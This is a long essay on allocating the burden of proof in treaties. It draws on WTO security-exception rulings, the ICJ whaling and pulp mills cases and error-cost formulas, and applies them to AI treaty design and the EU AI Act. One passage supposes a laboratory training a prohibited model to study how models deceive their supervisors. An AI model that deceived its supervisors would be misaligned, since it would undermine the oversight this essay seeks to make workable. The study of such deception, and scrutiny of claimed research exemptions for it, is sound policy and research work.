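Ukraine complained that Russia had not even identified the emergency and so had not met its burden of proof. Russia said it could not disclose more and instead put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest and loses control of its border. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia pointed to a trade report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

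The panel accepted this as enough to identify the situation. It found that the situation was an emergency, based on United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions. It called Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", and Russia won. The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can invoke the exception even if it helped to cause the emergency.

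When the WTO's members adopted the ruling, the United States objected that the panel "had made Russia's case for it". The objection has some force. In the fruit-testing dispute, the Appellate Body had reversed a finding against Japan because the panel there had made the complainant's case. But if the panel in Russia's case had insisted on strict proof, it would have had to ignore a conflict that everyone involved knew about.

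The test is lenient, but a state can fail it. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had stopped beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its copyrights, and had refused to prosecute beoutQ, a company that pirated beIN's broadcasts. Saudi Arabia relied on an identical security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The 2020 panel accepted the restriction on lawyers because it fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It rejected the refusal to prosecute because prosecuting beoutQ would not have required any Saudi to deal with a Qatari. Weiler and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia appealed "to the void", meaning to an appeals body that could not hear the case, and that the two countries later settled.

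### The American tariffs and labels

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged them. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2022), the emergency the United States described was mainly a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity. In China's case, the WTO panel (2022) did not find, on the evidence before it, that the duties were "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

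A second ruling followed the same month. Hong Kong is a WTO member in its own right, but from 2020 the United States required goods made there to be marked "China", citing China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy. The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but held that the situation had not "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity" (The Star, *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US*, 2022). It concluded that the United States "has not demonstrated" an emergency (WTO, 2022), which suggests that doubt on this point counts against the state invoking the exception.

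The Hong Kong panel also disagreed with the Russian ruling about the order of proof. The panel in the Russian case had considered the exception first, so Russia had to justify measures before Ukraine had proved any breach. The Hong Kong panel held that "where there is no breach, there is nothing to justify". It reasoned that any exception puts some burden on the state invoking it, "even if minimal", and that the state should not have to bear that burden until the complainant has proved a breach.

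The United States refused to accept these rulings. USTR (2022), the American trade office, said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions. After the Hong Kong ruling, its spokesman said the country "will not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters", according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*. In January 2023 the United States appealed, calling national security a political matter "not susceptible to review" (United States, 2023). Because the Appellate Body had no members, the appeal put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely and let the duties stay, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States also said it would ask WTO members to agree on an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

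The American position has not been quite as absolute as these statements imply. In August 2023, a panel ruled against the duties China had imposed in retaliation. USTR (2023) welcomed that ruling for recognising that the American duties "are security measures". The United States accepted a panel's classification of its measures when the result helped it, although classifying a measure is different from deciding whether an emergency justified it.

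### What an empty Appellate Body does to Article XX

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal and has had fewer than three since 11 December 2019. The European Union says in EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) that the WTO has no longer guaranteed access to binding, two-tier dispute settlement since that date.

This is especially damaging to an after-the-fact defence such as Article XX, because a state's main legal reason to justify its measure properly is the risk of losing later, and an appeal to the empty tribunal removes that risk. For a state willing to appeal this way, every exception works much like a self-judging clause, even if its wording leaves the decision to a panel. Brazil had to respond to the 2007 ruling on retreaded tyres. Today it could appeal a panel's ruling and keep the exemption for its neighbours, unless it had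 promised the other side not to appeal.

The burden of proof still matters when a ruling takes effect. WTO members have authorised the European Union to take countermeasures against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. A published panel report may also embarrass a government that has appealed it.

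Little changed in 2026. Kanth (2026) reported in *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* that a new chair of the WTO's dispute settlement meetings had raised hopes for reform talks. But the United States told the April meeting that nobody had addressed its fundamental concerns (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and other WTO members created a substitute for the empty Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Japan joined in 2023. The MPIA uses a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Participants promise in advance not to appeal to the Appellate Body in disputes with each other. Instead, the losing side can take the case to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, who aim to decide within 90 days, and both sides must accept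 the award.

The first award under the MPIA, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. According to SUFE, Colombia has since told the other members that it changed its procedures to comply. The arrangement restores the force of the burden of proof, but only between participants, which do not include the United States.

### Whaling under a state's own permits

The London Protocol avoids some of this weakness because nobody may dump without first getting a permit from a national authority. But a permit is a weak check if the authority wants the activity to go ahead. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling shows the problem. Its members stopped setting catches for commercial whaling in the 1980s, but Article VIII, quoted by InforMEA, lets a state authorise its nationals "to kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research".

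Japan issued such permits every year. Its second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the programme was really commercial whaling.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that Article VIII gives a state discretion to refuse a permit or set its conditions, but held that whether a programme is for research does not depend simply on what that state thinks. The court asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and looked to Japan to explain the basis for its permits. It declined to define scientific research or adopt Australia's four proposed criteria, and it did not try to establish what Japanese officials privately wanted.

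Four kinds of evidence counted against Japan:

- **Alternatives to killing.** Australia pointed to satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and sound recordings, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* describes. The judges accepted that some lethal research could be reasonable, but they found little sign that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace part of the killing.
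- **Sample sizes.** The minke target was about twice that of the previous programme, and Japan did not adequately explain why.
- **Actual catches.** Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. It caught 18 fin whales in all and no humpbacks. Protesters caused part of the shortfall, but Japan kept the same aims and targets, which made it doubtful that the research had ever needed so many whales.
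- **Results.** After about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives.

The International Court of Justice found that JARPA II involved activities that "can broadly be characterized as scientific research", as quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*. But the evidence did not establish that the program's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its aims, so the court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII.

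Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, argued that the court should have presumed that Japan acted in good faith and required Australia to establish with credible evidence that the programme was not reasonable research. The majority never said that Japan bore the burden of proof. But if a programme fails because the evidence "does not establish" that it is reasonable, doubt counts against the state that issued the permits.

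The dissent has a point, because the convention does not assign the burden of proof and a claimant must normally prove its accusation. The majority's approach is easier to defend on practical grounds, since Japan had designed the programme and chosen the sample sizes and was best placed to explain them. Australia could hardly prove that no good explanation existed.

Japan said it would comply, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). The judges expected Japan to take account of their reasoning before granting any new permits, as ASIL's *Australia v. Japan* notes. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In 2015 it began a new programme there that took 333 minke whales a year, again under permits it issued itself.

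Shortly before that hunt, Japan also excluded disputes about the sea's living resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ruling had helped reduce the catch, but it could not stop Japan from withdrawing its consent to cases like Australia's.

### Security and research exemptions for AI

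Some AI laws already exempt military or research work, and states would probably demand similar exemptions in a treaty. Suppose a treaty banned very large training runs except those that a member "considers necessary" for its security. Under the test from the Russian case, the member would only have to show a plausible link between the run and its security. A capable general-purpose model can help with intelligence analysis, logistics and cyberdefence, so almost any large run would pass.

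The outside check would then depend almost entirely on the listed circumstances, and some newer trade agreements have loosened or dropped the list. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no list and lets a party take any measure it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, keeps a list but adds the protection of critical public infrastructure. A government could describe much AI development in those terms. Even a requirement to show an emergency might be a weak check in an arms race, since each side could cite tensions that the race had created.

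The whaling test looks more useful for safety research because reviewers can apply it without establishing a motive. If a laboratory wanted an exemption to train a prohibited model so that it could study how models deceive their supervisors, reviewers could ask why the study needs so much computing power, whether a smaller model would answer the same question, and what earlier exempt projects had produced. They could also check whether the laboratory later sold access to the model. These questions would make a badly designed pretext harder to maintain, though they would not expose every false claim. But the review would have to start before training does. The whaling judgment came nine years after JARPA II began, while a training run may last only months and others can copy the finished model.

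The main argument for outside review is that if a state can exempt its own projects from a treaty, its rivals can exempt theirs too, so the treaty gives it little assurance. A Dutch delegate raised this worry in 1947, saying the security exception might be "a very big loophole in the whole Charter".

Governments also have serious reasons to refuse to explain why a military model is necessary, since the explanation could reveal what a country can do or where it is vulnerable. Article XXI lets states withhold such information, but according to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, no panel has explicitly defined how withholding it affects the panel's assessment of the exception. If panels count silence against a state, it may have to choose between its secrets and its exemption, but if they don't, the burden of proof has little effect.

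Governments also question whether outsiders should make these decisions. American lawyers told the WTO panel in the Hong Kong case that security involves an "inherently political and subjective judgment". A government, unlike a tribunal, answers to its own people if their defences fail. A mistake may also do much more harm than in a dispute over tyres, especially if doubt counts against a state that still has little evidence of a new threat. A state that expects to lose such cases may refuse to join, or may leave, as Japan did.

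These objections are stronger against letting outsiders decide what a country's defence requires than against letting them check facts. A member could still decide for itself whether an exemption was necessary, while inspectors bound to secrecy verified the size of a training run, the date it began and whether the model stayed within its declared use. At a minimum, the agreement could require members to report each exemption when they claim it and when it ends. The WTO's services agreement already requires this for security measures "to the fullest extent possible", although that wording lets each state judge how much it can report.

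## How should a treaty's drafters decide who bears the burden?

Drafters should generally put the burden of proof on the side whose wrongful defeat would do less harm. They should also consider who holds the evidence, how often accusations of this kind are true, and how much it costs to prove the point. Economists and lawyers developed these considerations for ordinary lawsuits. They apply fairly well to treaties, though they can conflict.

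### Why accusers usually have to prove their case

Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* analyses a simple lawsuit. A single body of evidence shows whether the claim is good, and the court sees it only if one party pays to present it. If neither does, the side with the burden loses. The best rule minimises the sum of "process costs" (what the parties spend on evidence and bargaining) and "error costs" (the damage from wrong outcomes).

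If claimants always knew whether their claims were good, and every case went to court, this model would seem to favour putting the burden on the defendant. Nobody would bring a bad claim, because it would fail, so making claimants prove their good claims would only waste money.

But claimants are often unsure, and some bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement. Suppose an exporting country would gain $10 million if a WTO panel struck down an importing country's health rule, and has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the importing country must prove that its rule is lawful, the complaint is worth bringing as long as it costs less than $1 million. The importing country may prefer to give way if proving this would cost it more than $1 million. Putting the burden of proof on the complainant makes such complaints more expensive to bring.

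Hay concludes that claimants should normally bear the burden, because most potential disputes do not involve a valid claim. Any of four conditions, if strong enough, could justify putting the burden on the defendant instead.

| Condition | Example from ordinary law | What the drafters of an AI treaty would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is probably good, given what the court already knows | A motorist ran a red light just before an accident | How many projects of this kind have a prohibited purpose |
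| Proof would cost the claimant more | Goods spoiled while the defendant was storing them | Whether inspectors or other states can see the code, data and records |
| The claimant has more at stake | Fraud is the reverse case, because the accused may lose a reputation as well as money | What a ruling would mean for each side beyond the project in dispute |
| Wrongly clearing the defendant would do more harm than wrongly condemning it | A court clears a drug that causes birth defects, and companies go on to sell similar ones | Whether anyone could undo the harm from a project that should not have gone ahead |

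The frequency of violations within a category depends partly on how broadly drafters define it. Most AI training is harmless, so presuming that every training run is dangerous would mainly burden innocent developers. A presumption that covered only very large runs using data on dangerous pathogens would probably burden fewer innocent developers, and would be easier to justify.

Proof can also cost more than some parties can afford. A $2 million safety study would hardly matter to a company spending $1 billion on a model, but it could stop a university project whose entire budget is less than $2 million. Whether a project went ahead would then depend more on the developer's wealth than on the project's danger.

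### Do these considerations explain the WTO's rules?

One explanation of why the burden of proof differs between GATT Article XX and the SPS Agreement does not assume that the WTO values trade above health. A respondent needs Article XX only after the complainant has proved a breach. At that point the respondent will lose unless it raises a defence, and raising one takes little effort, so many of these defences are likely to be weak. The respondent also knows best how it enforces its own measure. Both points favour making the respondent prove the defence.

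In an SPS dispute, nobody has yet proved a breach, so there is less reason to expect the respondent to be in the wrong. If the respondent bore the initial burden, exporting countries could bring speculative complaints and wait for its proof to fail. But the respondent has better access to the evidence, which is a reason to keep the complainant's initial burden light. Article 5.8 already helps complainants by letting them ask a state for the reasons behind its measure.

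The same considerations can support the opposite rule for Article XX. Information about a government's measure is often public, and complainants may know more than the respondent about less restrictive alternatives or how the measure affects their exporters. Wrongly striking down a health measure may also do more damage than wrongly keeping a protectionist one. On this view, the respondent should only have to identify the paragraph it relies on and give its reasons, and the complainant should have to prove that the defence fails.

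The choice between these views depends partly on how often Article XX defences deserve to succeed, which nobody has measured. Public Citizen counted two successes in 48 attempts, but that doesn't show how many deserved to succeed, because respondents bore the burden of proof in those cases. Some of the failed defences might have succeeded if complainants had borne it instead.

### Does the side with the evidence have to bear the burden?

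Drafters can require disclosure, which weakens the case for shifting the burden of proof to the party that holds the evidence. For example, a treaty could require a developer with the only copy of a training log to hand it over. The tribunal might still be unsure what the project was for, but the developer's earlier control of the log would be no reason for it to lose.

Tribunals can also look for evidence themselves. Horn and Mavroidis note that a WTO panel may ask the parties any question it considers appropriate and may consult outside experts, although it can rule only on the claims before it. An AI inspectorate with the power to enter sites and copy records would depend even less on what the parties chose to submit.

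The argument for moving the burden to the developer is stronger if a disclosure duty would be hard to enforce, or if developers might never create the useful records. A developer that will have to prove a permitted purpose has a reason to write down its plans and keep its logs, while one that only has to answer accusations may do better by keeping few records. Drafters could address this by requiring developers to keep records and letting the tribunal draw conclusions against them if records are missing. The burden would then stay with the accuser when the developer had cooperated fully.

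### How likely must a danger be before an authority stops an activity?

The cost of error is the consideration that drafters can most easily put into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an activity is dangerous, *H* the harm of wrongly allowing it, and *B* the benefit lost by wrongly stopping it. Allowing the activity has an expected error cost of *pH*. Stopping it has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. An authority that wants to minimise these costs should therefore stop the activity when:

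*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the authority should stop an activity that is 98 per cent likely to be safe. If *B* is four times *H*, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Medical decision theory uses a version of the formula to find the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says that doctors have not widely used it because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice.

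In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, Page (1983) derived an equivalent rule for hazardous chemicals. In the example, a woman takes an anti-nausea drug during pregnancy, her child is born without arms, and she sues the manufacturer for $1 million. The two possible errors seem equally bad, because either way one side wrongly loses $1 million. But the ruling also affects whether manufacturers sell similar drugs in future, and at that scale the two errors do different amounts of harm.

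Page supposes that 10 million women would each get $30 of net benefit from such a drug, or $300 million. If the drug is dangerous, it will injure 1,000 children at a cost of $1 billion. Wrongly stopping it costs $300 million. Wrongly allowing it costs $700 million, because the women's relief from nausea offsets $300 million of the harm. The threshold is 300/(300 + 700), or 30 per cent. A court that put the probability of danger at 45 per cent should find the manufacturer liable, even though the drug is more likely to be safe than not.

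Page then imagines 1,000 similar cases, with a probability of danger of 10 per cent in 300, 40 per cent in 500 and 80 per cent in 200. The table compares Page's threshold with the usual more-likely-than-not standard, assuming each case has the same costs as the drug.

| | Stop above 30 per cent | Stop above 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs stopped | 700 | 200 |
| Safe drugs wrongly stopped | 340 | 40 |
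| Dangerous drugs wrongly allowed | 30 | 230 |
| Total cost of errors | $123 billion | $173 billion |

The lower threshold produces 100 more errors but costs $50 billion less. It could be hard to defend politically, because nearly half of the drugs it stops are safe.

Drafters can put the burden on either side without changing the threshold. If the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of danger, they could require an objector to show that the chance is at least that high, or require the developer to show that its project is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. If they moved the burden to the developer but kept the more-likely-than-not standard, the threshold would rise to about 50 per cent, which is far too lenient when *H* is 99 times *B*. Drafters who fear a catastrophe therefore need to set the standard of proof as well as the burden. The burden still determines who pays for the evidence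 and who loses if nobody produces any.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is hard to apply to a new technology because *B* and *H* are difficult to estimate and experts may disagree widely about *p*. Page points out that the way an authority handles this disagreement can affect its decision. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and the authority thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true risk is 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. The risk is probably below the threshold, but the weighted average of the two estimates is about 2 per cent, so under the formula the authority should stop the activity. An authority that asks only whether the risk "probably" exceeds the threshold will tend to be lenient about unlikely disasters.

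An authority can also count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical formula assumes the probability of disease is independent of the value of the outcomes. The formula fails if doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A regulator could make a similar mistake with AI. If *p* is already the probability that someone will misuse a model, the regulator should not also reduce *H* because misuse is unlikely.

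The formula suits permits better than penalties. A permit authority decides whether a particular activity may go ahead, whereas a tribunal that punishes past conduct also influences what other people do. If the tribunal's threshold is low, it may deter harmless projects as well as harmful ones, because developers fear being punished by mistake. Permit systems can change behaviour too, for example if developers hide their work or move it to a country outside the treaty.

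The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. The state that hosts an AI developer may receive much of the benefit while other countries bear much of the risk. If that state's own authority estimates *B* and *H*, it has a reason to favour a higher threshold than other countries would choose. The formula offers only two options, although an authority might be able to allow a smaller project, attach conditions or wait for a test result.

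### The same words can favour opposite sides

Article XX and the London Protocol both require whoever wants an exception to prove that it qualifies. The burden falls on a state that restricts trade to protect its people or environment under Article XX, but on whoever wants to put waste in the sea under the Protocol, so doubt about danger favors trade in the first case and protection in the second.

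Suppose nobody knows whether a new industrial residue is harmful. Under the Protocol, a company may not dump the residue unless it fits a listed category, and even then gaps in the evidence count against the permit. Suppose instead that a state bans imports of a product containing the residue, and another state proves the ban breaches the GATT. The importing state must then prove the ban is necessary to protect health, and if it can't, it is supposed to let the product in. WTO tribunals have made this easier to prove by letting states choose their own level of protection and rely on respectable minority opinions, but a state with no evidence of a risk would still lose.

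The difference comes from each treaty's basic rule. An AI treaty that required the party claiming an exception to prove its case could produce either result. If the basic rule guaranteed members access to advanced chips, with an exception for safety, a state that wanted to withhold chips from a suspicious project would have to prove the danger. If the basic rule banned large training runs, with an exception for safe ones, the developer would have to prove safety. Drafters who want to favour caution need to start with a restriction on the dangerous activity, because placing the burden on exceptions protects only what the basic rule protects.

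Both kinds of rule could apply to the same decision. The GATT's ban on quotas covers exports as well as imports. If an AI treaty obliged its members to stop selling chips to a country with unapproved projects, and that country belonged to the WTO, it could challenge the export ban there. The exporting state would then have to justify the ban under Article XX or the security exception, even though the AI treaty required it. The parties to an AI treaty could agree that it prevails over the GATT among themselves, but that would not bind WTO members outside the treaty.

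### Does international law put the burden on whoever creates the risk?

International law offers some support for this idea, but a treaty that merely mentions precaution is unlikely to shift the burden of proof. The clearest support comes from the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding resolution. Under paragraph 11, people should avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a significant risk must first be examined exhaustively, and "their proponents shall demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage". If the possible harmful effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

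A proponent can meet the first of these last two requirements by showing that a project is worth its risks, a comparison similar to the one in the error-cost rule. The second involves no such comparison, so, read literally, it would stop a very beneficial project because of a small gap in knowledge.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this approach is part of the precautionary principle. In *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, Ambrus (2012) describes shifting the burden as one interpretation of the principle, whose precise meaning remains uncertain. The WTO's Appellate Body had avoided much of this debate in the hormones case, where it held that precaution did not override the duty to assess risks.

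The International Court of Justice (2010) directly addressed the burden of proof in a dispute over two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on its bank of the River Uruguay, which it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the Orion mill would not cause significant damage. Alternatively, Argentina argued that the treaty placed an equal burden on both sides, so Uruguay had to show that the mill was harmless and Argentina had to show that it was harmful. Uruguay replied that precaution could not reverse the burden unless the treaty expressly provided for that.

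The judges rejected both of Argentina's arguments. They held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, and that this applies to respondents as well as claimants. A precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but it did not follow that this approach "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof". The judges dealt with unequal access to evidence without moving the burden, by expecting a respondent to cooperate in providing evidence it had that could help them resolve the dispute.

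Argentina won on procedure because Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had broken its environmental obligations. For example, it claimed that eucalyptus plantations supplying the Orion mill were affecting the river, but gave the judges no evidence. Cariboni (2010) reports in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* that, on pollution from the mill itself, the judges found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had failed to take due care. Cariboni thought the ruling had exposed weak rules against polluting the river, and that the reasons some evidence was missing might be more worrying.

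Argentina also argued, unsuccessfully, that Uruguay should not build until the court had ruled. Uruguay objected that this would let either country block the other's projects. The judges held that Uruguay had to wait until the negotiation period ended in February 2006, but could then build "at its own risk". The Orion mill began operating in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment. The judges stressed that environmental damage is often irreversible, but neither the burden of proof nor the duty to wait kept the mill closed while they considered the evidence.

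In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge regretted that the majority had not examined the precautionary principle, although both countries had invoked principles of environmental law. The majority's caution is understandable, since the 1975 treaty did not mention reversing the burden of proof and Uruguay had not agreed to it. An AI treaty can avoid this argument by specifying who loses if the evidence is insufficient, as the London Protocol does when an applicant describes waste too poorly for it to be assessed.

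### Does strong precaution forbid every option?

Critics object that strong precaution, applied consistently, would forbid every option. The effects of a new medicine are not fully understood, so the last part of the Charter's rule, if applied to health, would seem to require a ban. But nobody fully understands the effects of a ban either, since patients may suffer from the illness the medicine would have treated. Similarly, a ban on AI models that find security holes would keep the models from attackers but would also leave some holes open. If every option carries a poorly understood risk, a rule against such risks cannot help anyone choose. It may seem to help only because people have noticed one risk and overlooked another.

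One reply is that a treaty can apply precaution to a particular activity that has safer alternatives. The London Protocol restricts dumping at sea but does not forbid all waste disposal, and it requires authorities to compare dumping with the alternatives on land. This approach works less well if the restricted activity has no good substitute, as might happen if only an advanced AI model could find certain security holes in time.

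A weaker version of precaution also avoids the objection that precaution forbids every option, because it doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But a tribunal can't use this wording to decide who should lose when the evidence is unclear.

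Defenders of strong precaution can answer that a ban may be temporary while some damage is permanent. A government can later permit a model it wrongly banned, but it cannot recall one that people have copied around the world. This is a good reason to think *H* is often larger than *B*. This argument is weaker if further research is unlikely to resolve the doubt, because a temporary ban could then last indefinitely and the lost benefits would grow each year.

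The best reply is to count the risks on both sides. If a project might prevent attacks on hospitals, *B* should include the attacks that would succeed without it. *B* could then be as large as *H*, which would return the threshold to 50 per cent. This answers the objection, but an appeal to precaution is then no longer enough to settle a case without an estimate of what the activity might prevent.

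The objection is therefore convincing against the Charter's last requirement as a rule for all decisions. It is less convincing against a closed list such as the London Protocol's, because negotiators can compare the dangers of allowing and forbidding each activity when they write the list. They can revise the comparison later, but only as quickly as the treaty lets them change the list.

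## Where do AI laws and bills already make one side prove its case?

The European Union's AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers in two places. A company that trains a very large general-purpose model has to show that the model poses no "systemic risk" to avoid extra safety duties. A company that sells AI for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, has to be able to show why its product is not high-risk to avoid the rules for that category. American proposals from the autumn of 2026, none of which is law, range from a bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model to a bill that would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court.

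### The presumption about very large models

The EU AI Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. It uses the size of the training run as a proxy for these risks. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which enforces this part of the law, the Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train a model.

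The presumption doesn't ban anything, but it requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the provision, sets out how a provider can contest the classification. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. It may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the guidelines confirm that the provider bears the burden of rebutting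 the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities.

Those are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that a provider may argue that its model lacks them. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the decision before complying may have been in breach all along.

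The timing of the notification can make the burden harder to meet. Orrick notes that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, explains that developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know early that a model will cross the threshold. Nobody can properly test the capabilities of an unfinished model, so a provider that submits its arguments with an early notification may have to rely on predictions.

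Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected. If a provider won, its model would not appear on the list, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any provider has won.

This presumption avoids much of the dual-use problem because it concerns what a model can do, which both sides can check with the same tests. The provider does not have to prove what it wants the model for. But a purely defensive project gets no credit for its purpose. That is tolerable when the consequence is more testing and reporting, but a treaty that attached a ban to the same presumption would stop capable defensive models along with offensive ones.

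As the most advanced models improve, a model just above 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, so the "exceptional" argument could become common. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it must first find that the model meets criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

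Retraining that uses little computing power is a bigger gap. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another company used 10^24 FLOP to retrain it to find security holes. The second company would have used about 3 per cent of the original amount, far below the limit, even though the retraining might have greatly changed what the model could do.

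### Showing that a listed use is not high-risk

A separate part of the Act covers AI systems intended for particular uses. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system counts as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
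- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review; or
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption.

The provider applies the test itself. Before selling the system, it must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. It must give national authorities the documentation if they ask, but it doesn't need their approval. This works much like an after-the-fact defence, except that the provider must write down its justification before it acts. An authority can then compare the documentation with the product, and the provider will find it harder to invent a better reason later.

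Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6, gives examples of how the exemption applies. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's instructions is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks or scores material by how useful it is to a human assessor does more than a narrow procedural task. Software that looks for deviations in past hiring decisions may be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

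The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would let a provider use the exemption only if it "can demonstrate" that a condition applies. A provider also could not avoid the high-risk label by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts, because authorities would assess the parts together. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, the draft resolves genuine doubt in favour of the high-risk label.

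The European Commission's draft guidelines give more weight to the label "exemption" than the WTO's Appellate Body gave to "exception" in the beef hormones case. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exemptions from rules that protect fundamental rights. The guidelines will not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read Article 6 differently.

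The draft also covers products with many uses. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider otherwise presents the product as suitable for them. If the provider markets a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the authorities will treat those uses as intended.

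This makes purpose much easier to prove, because a company selling a product has to tell customers what it is for, and an authority can read the brochure instead of inferring the developer's intent. A state training a cyberweapon in secret has no customers to inform, so a treaty could not rely on the same evidence.

The law required the European Commission to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published the draft in May and took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The EU also amended the Act in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duties to document an exemption and register the system, but reduces the information that providers must register. It also postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August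 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Article 6, so nobody yet knows how well the duty to document works in practice.

The same EU amendment contains a more promising rule for dual-use technology. It bans the sale of an AI system if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Many ordinary image generators could make these images, so a ban based only on intended purpose would miss them, and a ban on every capable system would be far too broad. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make such images. Providers will presumably have to produce the evidence about safeguards, since a recital counts measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the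 danger.

### The research exemption and the escaped agents
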